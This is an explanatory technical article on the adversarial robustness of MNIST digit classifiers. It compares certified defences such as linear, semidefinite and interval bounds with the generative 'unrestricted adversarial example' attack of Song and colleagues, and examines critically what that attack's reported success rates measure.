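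A method that needs less computation gives each unit an interval and assumes that the units in a layer can take any combination of values in their intervals. Wong and Kolter tried this on a small random network. One output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and their own enclosure came close to that, but the interval method gave −11.68 to 13.47. They called such bounds "essentially vacuous".

For training, they computed the loss from the nine values of J instead of the true margins. The resulting loss is never less than the loss under the worst attack. Some runs got stuck at first, but starting with ε = 0.05 and gradually raising it to 0.1 fixed them.

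| Error on the MNIST test set, ε = 0.1 (per cent) | Ordinary training | Training on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| FGSM | 50.01 | 3.93 |
| PGD | 81.68 | 4.11 |
| Proved upper limit for any attack | 100 | 5.82 |

The worst-case accuracy of the certified network is therefore between 94.18 and 95.89 per cent. Training left few hidden units with a range that included zero, so few triangles had any slack. The network had two convolutional layers and took about five hours to train on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

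### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one network, one image x and one ε. It guarantees that the network gives the same answer for x as for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

A certificate guarantees that no allowed change will alter the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a test image has a recorded label, the prediction can be checked against it, and a certificate for a correct prediction shows that it stays correct under every allowed change. A new image has no label to check against. Wong and Kolter pointed out that the network could be misclassifying such an image, in which case the certificate shows only that small changes won't alter the mistake. Later attacks, including some on randomised smoothing, another way to obtain certificates, deliberately produced misclassified images that still received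 certificates.

Wong and Kolter proposed using certificates to detect possible attacks among new images. Suppose an attacker takes a correctly classified image x and finds an adversarial example x′ within ε of it. Then x is also within ε of x′ and is classified differently, so x′ cannot have a certificate. Flagging every image without one would catch all attacks of this type, along with some harmless images. It could miss an attack image that isn't within ε of a correctly classified one.

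A certificate for one 3 also doesn't carry over to other 3s. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can change pixels along its edges from nearly blank to nearly black, far more than ε = 0.1 allows. The shifted digit needs its own certificate, which it may not have.

The proof also does not establish that people would read every image within ε the same way. If an allowed change turned a 3 into an 8, a certificate would guarantee that the network still classified the image as a 3. People later disagreed with the certified answers of one MNIST network.

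Finally, the software that computes a certificate can be wrong even when the theorem is right, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers and computers round them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be easy to certify, describes flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in one certifier's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

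### Certifying networks trained in other ways

Each of the two bounds of 2017 and 2018 certified few images on a network trained without it. The linear programme left 97 per cent of images uncertified on the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, and the gradient bound left 93 per cent uncertified on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. PGD caused less than 20 per cent error on either network.

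Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, set out to certify networks regardless of how they were trained. They wrote the ReLU as three conditions on its input a and output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0

The third condition makes z equal to either 0 or a, and the first two ensure that it is the larger one. The conditions contain only single unknowns and products of two unknowns, so the table-of-products method applies again. The table now covers the pixels and the units of every hidden layer, and the problem has to be solved separately for each image and each rival digit.

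For a single ReLU, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from products that link different units. In an example from the paper, two inputs p and q each range from −ε to ε, and two hidden units compute ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p − q). Their outputs total at most 2ε. The triangles allow each unit to output 1.5ε when p = ε and q = 0, for a total of 3ε. The semidefinite relaxation limits the total to (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

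Raghunathan and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 random test images at ε = 0.1. The first two networks in the table had one hidden layer of 500 units. The third was an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers and no convolutions.

| Images without a certificate (per cent) | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
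| Gradient bound | 35 | 93 | not applicable |
| Linear programme | 97 | 22 | 100 |
| New semidefinite bound | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Error under PGD, for comparison | 15 | 18 | 9 |

The new bound did best on all three networks, even against the bounds that two of them had been trained on. The result for the adversarially trained network shows that much of its robustness was real, although the linear programme could not prove it. Much of Wong and Kolter's lead came from using convolutional layers, since their method left 22 per cent of images uncertified on a network with one hidden layer, compared with 5.82 per cent on their convolutional network.

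Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes for each semidefinite calculation, compared with five for the linear programme. Off-the-shelf solvers could not handle a large convolutional network such as that of Mądry and colleagues, and it was still unknown whether that network was truly robust. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that Tjeng and Tedrake, who had made exact search much faster, could certify some smaller convolutional networks. At ε = 0.1, the certified error was 4.4 per cent for a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method and 7.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one.

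### Interval training

The best certified results on MNIST now come from training with the kind of interval that Wong and Kolter had found vacuous. The method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced for training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out how it works. Each layer starts with an interval for every input, described by its centre c and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

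centre: Wc + b, half-width: |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval, so −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. At input 0 the interval permits outputs up to 2, where the triangle permits only 2/3.

IBP is thus much looser for a given ReLU, but it takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The looseness matters less once the network has trained on the intervals, because training pushes the weights towards values that keep them narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations for why training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks. One is that tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth and harder to minimise. The other is that IBP training does more to tighten the network's own bounds.

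In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a network trained for ε = 0.3 with Wong and Kolter's bound correctly classified 82 per cent of 300 MNIST images before any attack, compared with 99 per cent for a network trained with IBP.

IBP training can fail if it begins at full strength, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually from a small value and shifted the weight in the loss from clean images to the interval bound. Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter bound for the final scores. The tighter bound comes from CROWN, a method that encloses each ReLU between straight lines and works backwards through the network, much as Wong and Kolter's method does. During training, CROWN-IBP moves gradually from the CROWN bound to plain intervals.

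More recent methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. SABR uses PGD to find a promising point for an attack, then propagates a small box around it instead of the whole region within ε. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains the network to match an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while also lowering the IBP loss.

Some of these training losses are no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss. That doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate program computes them after training. The 2026 studies use α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for such programs every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). It first computes straight-line bounds. If they fail, it splits the problem into cases, for example with a given ReLU on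 or off, and bounds each case separately. With enough time this settles every image, but researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count unfinished images as uncertified.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

| Training method | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 (per cent) | At ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound, 2018 | 65 | – |
| Wong and Kolter, 2018 | 94.18 | – |
| IBP, 2025 | 98.26 | 93.80 |
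| SABR, 2025 | 98.40 | 93.68 |
| MTL-IBP, 2025 | 98.37 | 93.90 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.53 | 93.98 |
| IBP with new settings, 2026 | – | 94.00 |

The 2025 figures come from CTBench, a benchmark in which Mao and colleagues retrained earlier methods under the same conditions. The last row is from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched automatically for better training settings. Their network's accuracy at ε = 0.3 is proved to be at least 94.00 per cent, six points higher than the 88.00 per cent to which attacks have reduced Mądry and colleagues' network.

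The upper and lower limits on robust accuracy have also become nearly equal. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack reduced the AD-CERT network's accuracy to 98.55 per cent, while 98.53 per cent of the images had certificates, which leaves two undecided in a test set of 10,000. At ε = 0.3, the limits were 94.64 and 93.98 per cent.

The ranking of the recent methods means much less. At ε = 0.3, plain IBP and AD-CERT are also only two images apart. Kaulen and colleagues think IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on this benchmark. They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set, though they followed it for comparability. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

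Networks trained only against attacks remain hard to certify. The teacher network that Melis and colleagues used for AD-CERT at ε = 0.3 kept 93.83 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the certified network's 94.64 per cent. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images they tried, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

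## May 2018: an attack that generates new digits

The attacks and certificates of 2017 and early 2018 all start from an existing image. In May 2018 Yang Song, Rui Shu, Nate Kushman and Stefano Ermon described an attack that searches a generator's latent codes instead. They motivated it by arguing that an attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign could also make a new sign, perhaps smaller or in a different font, that people still recognise but a classifier does not.

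### Two definitions

Let O be the set of images that look legitimate to people, and let o(x) be the label people give to an image x in O. The classifier's answer f(x) exists for every image, including static and scribbles that people could not label. Given a set T of test images, Song and colleagues define the norm-bounded adversarial examples as

A₁ = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

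In words, x lies within ε of a test image that the network classifies correctly, people give both images the same label, and the network misreads x. The definition of unrestricted adversarial examples keeps only the last of these conditions:

A₂ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Every image in A₁ is in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all that A₂ requires, so A₂ contains A₁. A₁ doesn't contain all of A₂, because a newly written 3 that the network classifies as an 8 may be further than ε from every test image.

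The definition of A₂ doesn't involve an attacker, so it includes a network's ordinary mistakes. Wong and Kolter's certified network misread 1.80 per cent of the clean test images, which gave it 180 unrestricted adversarial examples before anyone attacked it. Such images exist for any imperfect classifier, but Song and colleagues set out to show that an attacker can produce them at will.

The harder part of the definition is o, which no formula can compute. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which set out the rules of a contest that September, avoided doubtful cases by accepting only unambiguous pictures of a bird or a bicycle. A model could abstain, but a single confident mistake on such a picture meant the defence was broken. Song and colleagues called their images "generative adversarial examples" in the first version of their paper and later adopted the broader term "unrestricted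 adversarial examples". *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) still uses that term.

### A generator that takes requests

A perfect generator g(z, y) could produce every legitimate image, so an attacker could in principle list all the unrestricted adversarial examples by checking which latent codes z and requested digits y give f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Song and colleagues approximated this generator with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network.

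In the original GAN, the second network outputs the probability that an image is real. Once that network is almost always right, small improvements in the generated images barely change its output, and the generator has little gradient to learn from. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unbounded score d(x), computed by a network called the critic. Training the critic widens the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, under the condition that two images' scores never differ by more than the L2 distance between them.

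With this condition, the best critic's gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the generated images would have to move to turn into the real ones. The gap therefore shrinks as the generated images get closer to the real ones, which gives the generator a useful signal even while its images are poor.

The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the condition by clipping the critic's weights to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping produced overly simple critics and gradients that vanished or exploded. They replaced it with a penalty on the critic's slope. At each step they picked a random point x̂ on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and added

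λ · (‖∇d(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²

to the critic's loss, with λ = 10. The target is 1 because the best possible critic has a slope of exactly 1 along lines that join matching real and generated images. They tried 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs. For one middling quality threshold, 147 designs reached it only with the new method, 42 reached it with both the new method and an ordinary GAN, and none reached it only with the ordinary GAN.

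The requested label comes from the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, introduced. Its generator receives a label along with the random code, and an auxiliary classifier c learns to name the class of an image. Song and colleagues combined the two methods. Write c(y | x) for the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to label y. The critic and the auxiliary classifier together minimise

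E[d(g(z, y))] − E[d(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇d(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²] − E[log c(y | x)]

and the generator minimises

−E[d(g(z, y))] − E[log c(y | g(z, y))]

The first term of the generator's objective rewards images that score as real, and the second rewards images that the auxiliary classifier classifies as the requested digit. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the second term, which would reward unrecognisable digits.) In these formulas, the auxiliary classifier learns only from real digits. Odena and colleagues also trained theirs on generated images labelled with the requested digit, which can teach it to classify a malformed 3 as a 3.

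Nothing guarantees that g(z, 3) looks like a 3. Odena and colleagues trained AC-GANs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used a standard image classifier to label the generated images. It recognised the requested class in 10.1 per cent of them, compared with about 81 per cent of real photographs at the same resolution. Generating ten grey-scale digits is a much easier task. A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper noted that it was unknown whether the attack would work on ImageNet, since GANs had such trouble with complex images.

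### The loss, term by term

After training, the attacker freezes the generator and searches for a code z. Let s be the digit requested from the generator and t the wrong answer wanted from the target network. The search minimises

ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer:

ℒ₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))

where f(t | x) is the probability the target network gives to t. For an untargeted attack, Song and colleagues replaced t with whichever wrong digit currently has the highest probability. If the network gives a generated 3 a probability of 0.90 for 3, 0.06 for 8 and 0.04 for 5, the search pushes towards 8, though it may switch to 5 later.

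The second term keeps the code near its random starting point z⁰:

ℒ₁ = (1/m) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ρ, 0)

Here m is the number of entries in the code and ρ is the distance each entry can move from its starting value without penalty. Song and colleagues call this margin ε, but it applies to the latent code, not the pixels. Suppose the code has 128 entries, as in the generator of Gulrajani and colleagues, with ρ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 50. An entry that starts at 0.40 can move between 0.30 and 0.50 without penalty. If it ends at 0.90, it is 0.4 outside the margin, which adds 50 × 0.4/128, or about 0.16, to the loss. If all 128 entries end 0.2 from their starting values, the penalty is 5. This is more than the 3.9 by which ℒ₀ falls when the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

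Song and colleagues included ℒ₁ to make the generated images varied. Random codes give varied digits, so a search that stays near its random starting code should end at a different image each time. ℒ₁ also helps keep the code within the range the generator was trained on. The generator learned to draw recognisable digits from codes made of standard normal random numbers, and it may produce anything from a code far outside that range.

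The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier on the requested digit:

ℒ₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

Its value depends on the auxiliary classifier and the target network making different mistakes. If they do, an image that the target labels an 8 and the auxiliary classifier labels a 3 is probably a 3. Song and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis.

### The search

The search repeats the following steps until it finds an image.

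1. Draw a random starting code z⁰ from the standard normal distribution and set z equal to it.
2. Take T gradient steps, each of the form z ← z − α · ∂ℒ/∂z, where α is the step size.
3. Generate the image g(z, s) and submit it to the target network.
4. If the network answers t, keep the image. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

The gradient in step 2 passes through both networks. The attacker first computes how the loss changes with each pixel, as in PGD, and then uses the generator to compute how each entry of the code changes the pixels. PGD can change each pixel independently, whereas this search can make only changes that the generator can produce, such as a thicker stroke or a different slant. The search doesn't limit how much the pixels change. The attack requires white-box access to the target network.

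For example, an attacker might request a 3 that Mądry and colleagues' network will classify as an 8. This run uses invented numbers, with λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 0.

| Step | Probability of 8 | ℒ₀ | Average distance outside the margin | 50 · ℒ₁ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 3.30 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 2.36 |

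At step 0 the generator has drawn a 3, and the network classifies it correctly. Over the next 500 steps the ends of the strokes might curl inwards until the network classifies the image as an 8. The attacker then keeps the image and sends it to people to label, without telling them which digit was requested. The attack has succeeded if most of them read a 3. If they read an 8, the network was right and the generator has drawn the wrong digit. If the network had still classified the image as a 3 at step 500, the attacker would have discarded it and started again from another random code.

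Because of the restarts, every image the search returns fools the target network. The success rates that Song and colleagues reported, above 84 per cent, are therefore the share of returned images that people read as the requested digit, and exclude the starting codes that the search discarded.

### Adding noise to the pixels

Song and colleagues also tried a version that combines the search with a small change to the pixels. The image becomes

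g(z, s) + ε · tanh(τ)

where τ holds one adjustable number per pixel. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε and the attacker doesn't need PGD's projection step. The search adjusts z and τ together. It rescales the gradient for τ to length 1 before each step, which Song and colleagues found effective.

On MNIST, Song and colleagues set ε to 0.3, the limit under which Mądry and colleagues had trained their network. The entries of τ start as random numbers, so the noise is visible from the beginning. An entry of 1, for example, changes its pixel by 0.3 × 0.76, or about 0.23. Song and colleagues expected that noise this small would not change the true label. The noise made almost no difference to the success rate on MNIST.

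This version includes norm-bounded attacks as a special case. Replace the generator with a numbered list of the test images of digit s, so that z is a position in the list and g(z, s) is the image at that position. Then choose a random position, set λ₂ to zero and let λ₁ grow without limit. Moving to any other position now costs too much, so z stays where it is and the search can only adjust τ. What remains is

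minimise over τ: −log f(t | x + ε · tanh(τ))

for a fixed test image x. This is a targeted attack under an L∞ limit of ε, with an objective much like PGD's. An L2 attack would need a different noise term, because tanh limits each pixel separately.

### Settings on MNIST

| Network attacked | Type of attack | Pixel noise | λ₁ | λ₂ | Margin ρ | Step size α | Steps T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
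| Mądry and colleagues | Targeted | None, or 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Untargeted | None | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Wong and Kolter | Untargeted | None | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

The attacks on the two certified networks were untargeted because the certificates rule out any wrong answer, not just a particular one.

The most important setting is λ₂ = 0, which switches off the auxiliary classifier during every MNIST search, although that classifier had already helped to train the generator. Song and colleagues used a weight of 100 for their other two datasets, photographs of house numbers and of faces. On MNIST, nothing in the loss penalises a 3 for turning into an 8. The first term even rewards this change, since the surest way to get a good classifier to output 8 is to generate an 8. Only the generator's training and the margin around the starting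 code work against it, and neither evaluates the finished image. The evidence that the images show the requested digits therefore comes entirely from the people who labelled them.

Song and colleagues trained the generator on all 70,000 MNIST images, including the test set, on the assumption that attackers can collect a lot of data. The defended networks had trained on only 60,000, so the generator learned from 10,000 digits that weren't in their training data. The experiment therefore gave the attacker more data as well as a new method. The attack is still valid, since the threat model doesn't limit the attacker's data.

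Song and colleagues adapted their generator from the design that Gulrajani and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10, removing one block of layers because MNIST images are smaller and reducing the output from three colour channels to one. Their released code has separate programs for training the generator and running the attack. Training doesn't involve the target network, so an attacker can train one generator and use it against any number of classifiers.

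### Earlier attacks with generators

Others had already used GANs to fool classifiers. *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) trained one to generate domain names that a malware detector would classify as ordinary. A footnote in the paper defines adversarial examples broadly, as artificial samples that look realistic and are "not restricted" to small changes to existing ones. This is close to the definition of A₂.

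The search through latent codes also had a precedent in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017). Zhao and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST along with an inverter, a network that finds the latent code for a given image. Starting from a test image's code, they sampled 5,000 nearby codes at a time, widening the range until one of the resulting images changed the classifier's answer. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 led one network to read it as a 3. The method uses no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that an attacker can only query. But it starts from an existing image, and its generator takes no label. Formally, it requires only that the classifier's answer change, so a 5 that has really become a 3 would also qualify. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MNIST against a small random forest and an ordinary neural network, both undefended.

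AdvGAN is less similar to this attack than its name suggests. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator against a particular classifier to take an existing image and output a change to add to it. On MNIST they kept every pixel within 0.3 of the original, so the attack is norm-bounded. Once trained, the generator can alter 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second, without a search or further access to that classifier.

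One reviewer of Song and colleagues' NeurIPS 2018 submission wrote that "the originality is low" and complained that it cited neither AdvGAN nor DeepDGA. After the authors replied, the reviewer raised the score slightly but still asked them to tone down their claim to be the first to go beyond norm-bounded changes. The complaint is fair about the definition of an adversarial example, since DeepDGA had already used the broader definition, but it is weaker about the method, because AdvGAN alters existing images and DeepDGA generates text. Another reviewer found the idea "quite novel" but called the results against the certified and adversarially trained networks somewhat misleading, because those defences were only claimed to resist small changes.

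## What people saw in the generated digits, and what the success rates measure

The MNIST search can turn a requested 3 into an 8, so Song and colleagues needed people to identify the digit in each generated image. People read the requested digit in 85 to 89 per cent of the images generated to attack the three defended networks. This is strong evidence that the networks have adversarial examples far outside their certificates. It does not show how often the networks fail on generated digits, because people saw only images the networks had already misclassified.

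### Five labels for each image

Song and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each worker saw ten images on a page and labelled each one by clicking a digit, or N/A if the image did not look legitimate or did not belong to any class. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority vote became its true label.

As a check, the workers also labelled real MNIST digits, and 99.6 per cent of the majority votes matched the recorded labels. Careless labelling can therefore explain only a small part of the 11 to 15 per cent of generated images that did not get the requested label.

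The workers often disagreed, which the majority votes do not show. All five chose the same label for only a little over 40 to 50 per cent of the generated images, depending on the dataset. The plot of these votes covers only generated images, not real digits, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from odd-looking images and how much from the workers.

### Results on the certified networks

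For each certified network, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit, without pixel noise. The network misclassified all 10,000. The table gives the share that people read as the requested digit.

| Digit requested | Network of Raghunathan and colleagues (per cent) | Network of Wong and Kolter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
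| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

In a typical success, people read a generated image as a 0 and the network read it as a 7. The attack succeeded far less often on the digit 1 than on the others, and without the 1s the average success rates would be 90.8 and 92.3 per cent. The reason may be that a 1 is a single stroke. To make a network misread it, the search mostly has to bend the stroke or add ink, and either change can soon produce a real 7 or 4.

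The scoring is slightly strict because an attack counts as a success only if people see the requested digit. Suppose the attacker requests a 1, people read the image as a 7, and the network classifies it as a 2. The attack counts as a failure, even though the network is wrong and the image therefore fits the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example.

Wong and Kolter's network had a much stronger certificate, with a proved error limit of 5.8 per cent compared with 35 per cent for the other network, yet the attack's success rate was two points higher against it. The searches used different step sizes, so the two-point gap means little. But if the success rate measured robustness in the way the certificates do, it should have been much lower for Wong and Kolter's network.

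### Results on the adversarially trained network

Song and colleagues ran a targeted attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, generating 100 images for each of the 90 pairs of a requested digit and a wrong answer. They also attacked adversarially trained networks on their two other datasets, one of which contained faces to be classified as male or female.

| Adversarially trained network | Accuracy before attack (per cent) | Success of PGD | Generated images, no noise | Generated images with noise |
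|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| House numbers | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Faces | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The 10.4 per cent for MNIST is the best PGD result from the public leaderboard. Song and colleagues warned that the PGD column is not directly comparable with their results, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. They did not mention a more important difference. The PGD column gives the share of all test images that the network misreads under attack. The last two columns cover only images that the network misreads, and give the share of those that people read as the requested class.

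### What the percentage is a share of

A share q of the search's random starts end in an image that fools the network, and people read a share v of those images as the requested digit. The published success rate is v. The share of starts that produce a genuine adversarial example is q · v, which is a better measure of how easily the network fails.

Two invented networks show how far apart these figures can be.

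| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Images that fool the network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, images that people read as requested | 866 | 866 |
| Published success rate, v (per cent) | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Starts that give a genuine example, q · v (per cent) | 43.3 | 0.43 |

Two networks could both have a published rate of 86.6 per cent even if one start in 2 fools the first and one in 200 fools the second. Song and colleagues did not report how many starts they discarded, and their algorithm sets no limit on restarts, so their results cannot show which network the certified ones resemble. The difference may not matter to an attacker who needs only a few images, since a hundred times more computing is still feasible on MNIST, but it should matter a great deal to anyone comparing two defences.

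At ε = 0.1, PGD made Wong and Kolter's network misclassify 4.11 per cent of the test set, or 411 of 10,000 images. Changes that small rarely alter what people see, so people would probably give nearly all 411 images their original labels. By the measure used for the generated digits, PGD would then have a success rate close to 100 per cent, even though it fools the network on only about 4 per cent of the test images.

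The certified limit of 5.82 per cent can be compared with the 4.11 per cent, since both are shares of the whole test set. The 88.8 per cent is a share of images that had already fooled the network. Song and colleagues nevertheless printed the certified limits in the same table as their success rates, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the error rose from at most 5.8 per cent to 88.8 per cent.

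### What the label share can still reveal

The label share v carries some information about robustness. An image can enter the attacker's collection because the network misread a good digit or because the generator drew the wrong digit. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit 20 times in every 1,000 starts. If the network also misreads 180 good digits, v is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. If a more robust network misreads only 20 good digits, v falls to 50 per cent.

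A high v means the network's mistakes greatly outnumber the generator's. At 88.8 per cent, the network makes about eight mistakes for each one the generator makes. If the generator went wrong on 1 per cent of starts, about 8 per cent of starts would have given genuine adversarial examples against Wong and Kolter's network, and if it went wrong on 0.1 per cent, about 0.8 per cent would have. For networks A and B to have the same v, the generator would have to go wrong a hundred times more often in the attack on A. This could happen, because the search affects how often a requested 3 turns into an 8, but the same generator's error rate would probably not differ that much between the two attacks.

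Song and colleagues argued from theory that the network is more likely than the generator to be at fault. They modelled each as a random matrix with m inputs, n outputs and independent entries no larger than K in size. If every input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is no more than

4εK · √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm

A generator has few inputs and many outputs, such as 128 latent numbers and 784 pixels, while an MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 144εK for the generator and 1,613εK for the classifier, which suggests small changes disturb a classifier's scores more than a generator's pixels.

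The argument is weak evidence about real networks. Song and colleagues described its assumptions as strong and said they had not proved the result for non-linear functions. The weights of a trained network are not independent random numbers, and a higher upper limit on the change does not mean the actual change is larger. The workers' labels are far better evidence that the classifiers made most of these mistakes.

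### Telling generated digits from real ones

An attacker doesn't need a generator to beat a certified network, because PGD also succeeds once ε is well above the certified value. Song and colleagues replied that people can see the difference between the two attacks' images. They raised ε in a 100-step PGD attack until its success rate was similar to that of their generative attack. They then paired each adversarial image with a randomly chosen real digit and asked workers to pick out the synthetic one, so guessing would be right half the time.

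| Network | ε for PGD | Success of PGD (per cent) | PGD images spotted | Generated images spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.31 | 86.0 | 92.9 | 76.8 |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.2 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

The generated digits were harder to spot, but workers still identified them more than three-quarters of the time. Song and colleagues expected the gap between the methods to widen as generators and defences improved.

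The comparison also puts PGD at a disadvantage. Its success rate is presumably the usual one, the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies, which is a different quantity from the label share it is matched to. The generative search could discard its failures and start again. If PGD could do the same, it would not need ε = 0.31 against the network of Raghunathan and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, it already makes that network misclassify about 15 per cent of the test images. An attacker could keep only those images, and their backgrounds would be much cleaner than at ε = 0.31.

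A reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues objected mainly to the background. PGD leaves an obvious grey haze on what should be blank paper, but to the reviewer the images still looked like MNIST digits "with a fuzzed background". The reviewer thought the generated digits also looked tampered with, or at least clearly distorted. Colour photographs might have made a better test, since a busy background would hide such changes.

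The distortion could come from the search or from the generator. Showing people generated digits from before the search would have separated the two causes, but the experiment did not do this. Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2019) came close to making this comparison in *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*. They also attacked Wong and Kolter's network, but changed the generator instead of searching for codes. They trained an ordinary GAN on MNIST, then continued training it with an extra reward for images that Wong and Kolter's network misclassified. Any random code could then produce an adversarial digit, and they kept the images that the network did misclassify.

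In the paired test, 24 per cent of these digits went undetected, compared with 21.8 per cent of Song and colleagues' digits against the same network. Dunn and colleagues thought the difference was probably not statistically significant. They also ran a harder test, in which workers had to find one generated digit among nine real ones. Workers would miss a perfectly realistic digit 90 per cent of the time, and they missed Dunn and colleagues' digits about 50 per cent of the time.

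They repeated the harder test with the ordinary GAN, using digits that the network misclassified even though the GAN had not been trained to fool it. These escaped detection 53 per cent of the time. Most of the visible flaws therefore seem to come from the generator rather than the attack. The evidence isn't quite complete, because misclassified digits may look worse than the GAN's average output.

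*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a study of photographs, included in full the missing comparison between attacked and unaltered generated images. Workers judged whether images of scenes and objects were real or generated. They accepted 74.7 per cent of the generator's unaltered images as real, compared with 74.3 per cent when the attack changed the noise inputs, which control fine detail, and 70.8 per cent when it changed the style inputs. So on photographs, too, the attack added little to the flaws that the generated images already had.

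### The same digits on other networks

Song and colleagues next tested whether digits generated to fool one network also fool others. They took the images made to fool Mądry and colleagues' network, removed those that people had not read as the intended digit, and gave the rest to five other networks. Two were ResNets, deep networks in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers.

| Network | Accuracy on test digits (per cent) | On generated digits, no noise | On generated digits with noise |
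|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

The top row contains zeros because the search kept only images that this network misclassified. The most informative figure is the 95.1 per cent below them. This is the share of noise-free digits that an undefended network of the same design classified correctly, and it is almost as high as that network's accuracy on real digits. A standard classifier can therefore handle most of the generated digits, and the mistakes are largely specific to the attacked network.

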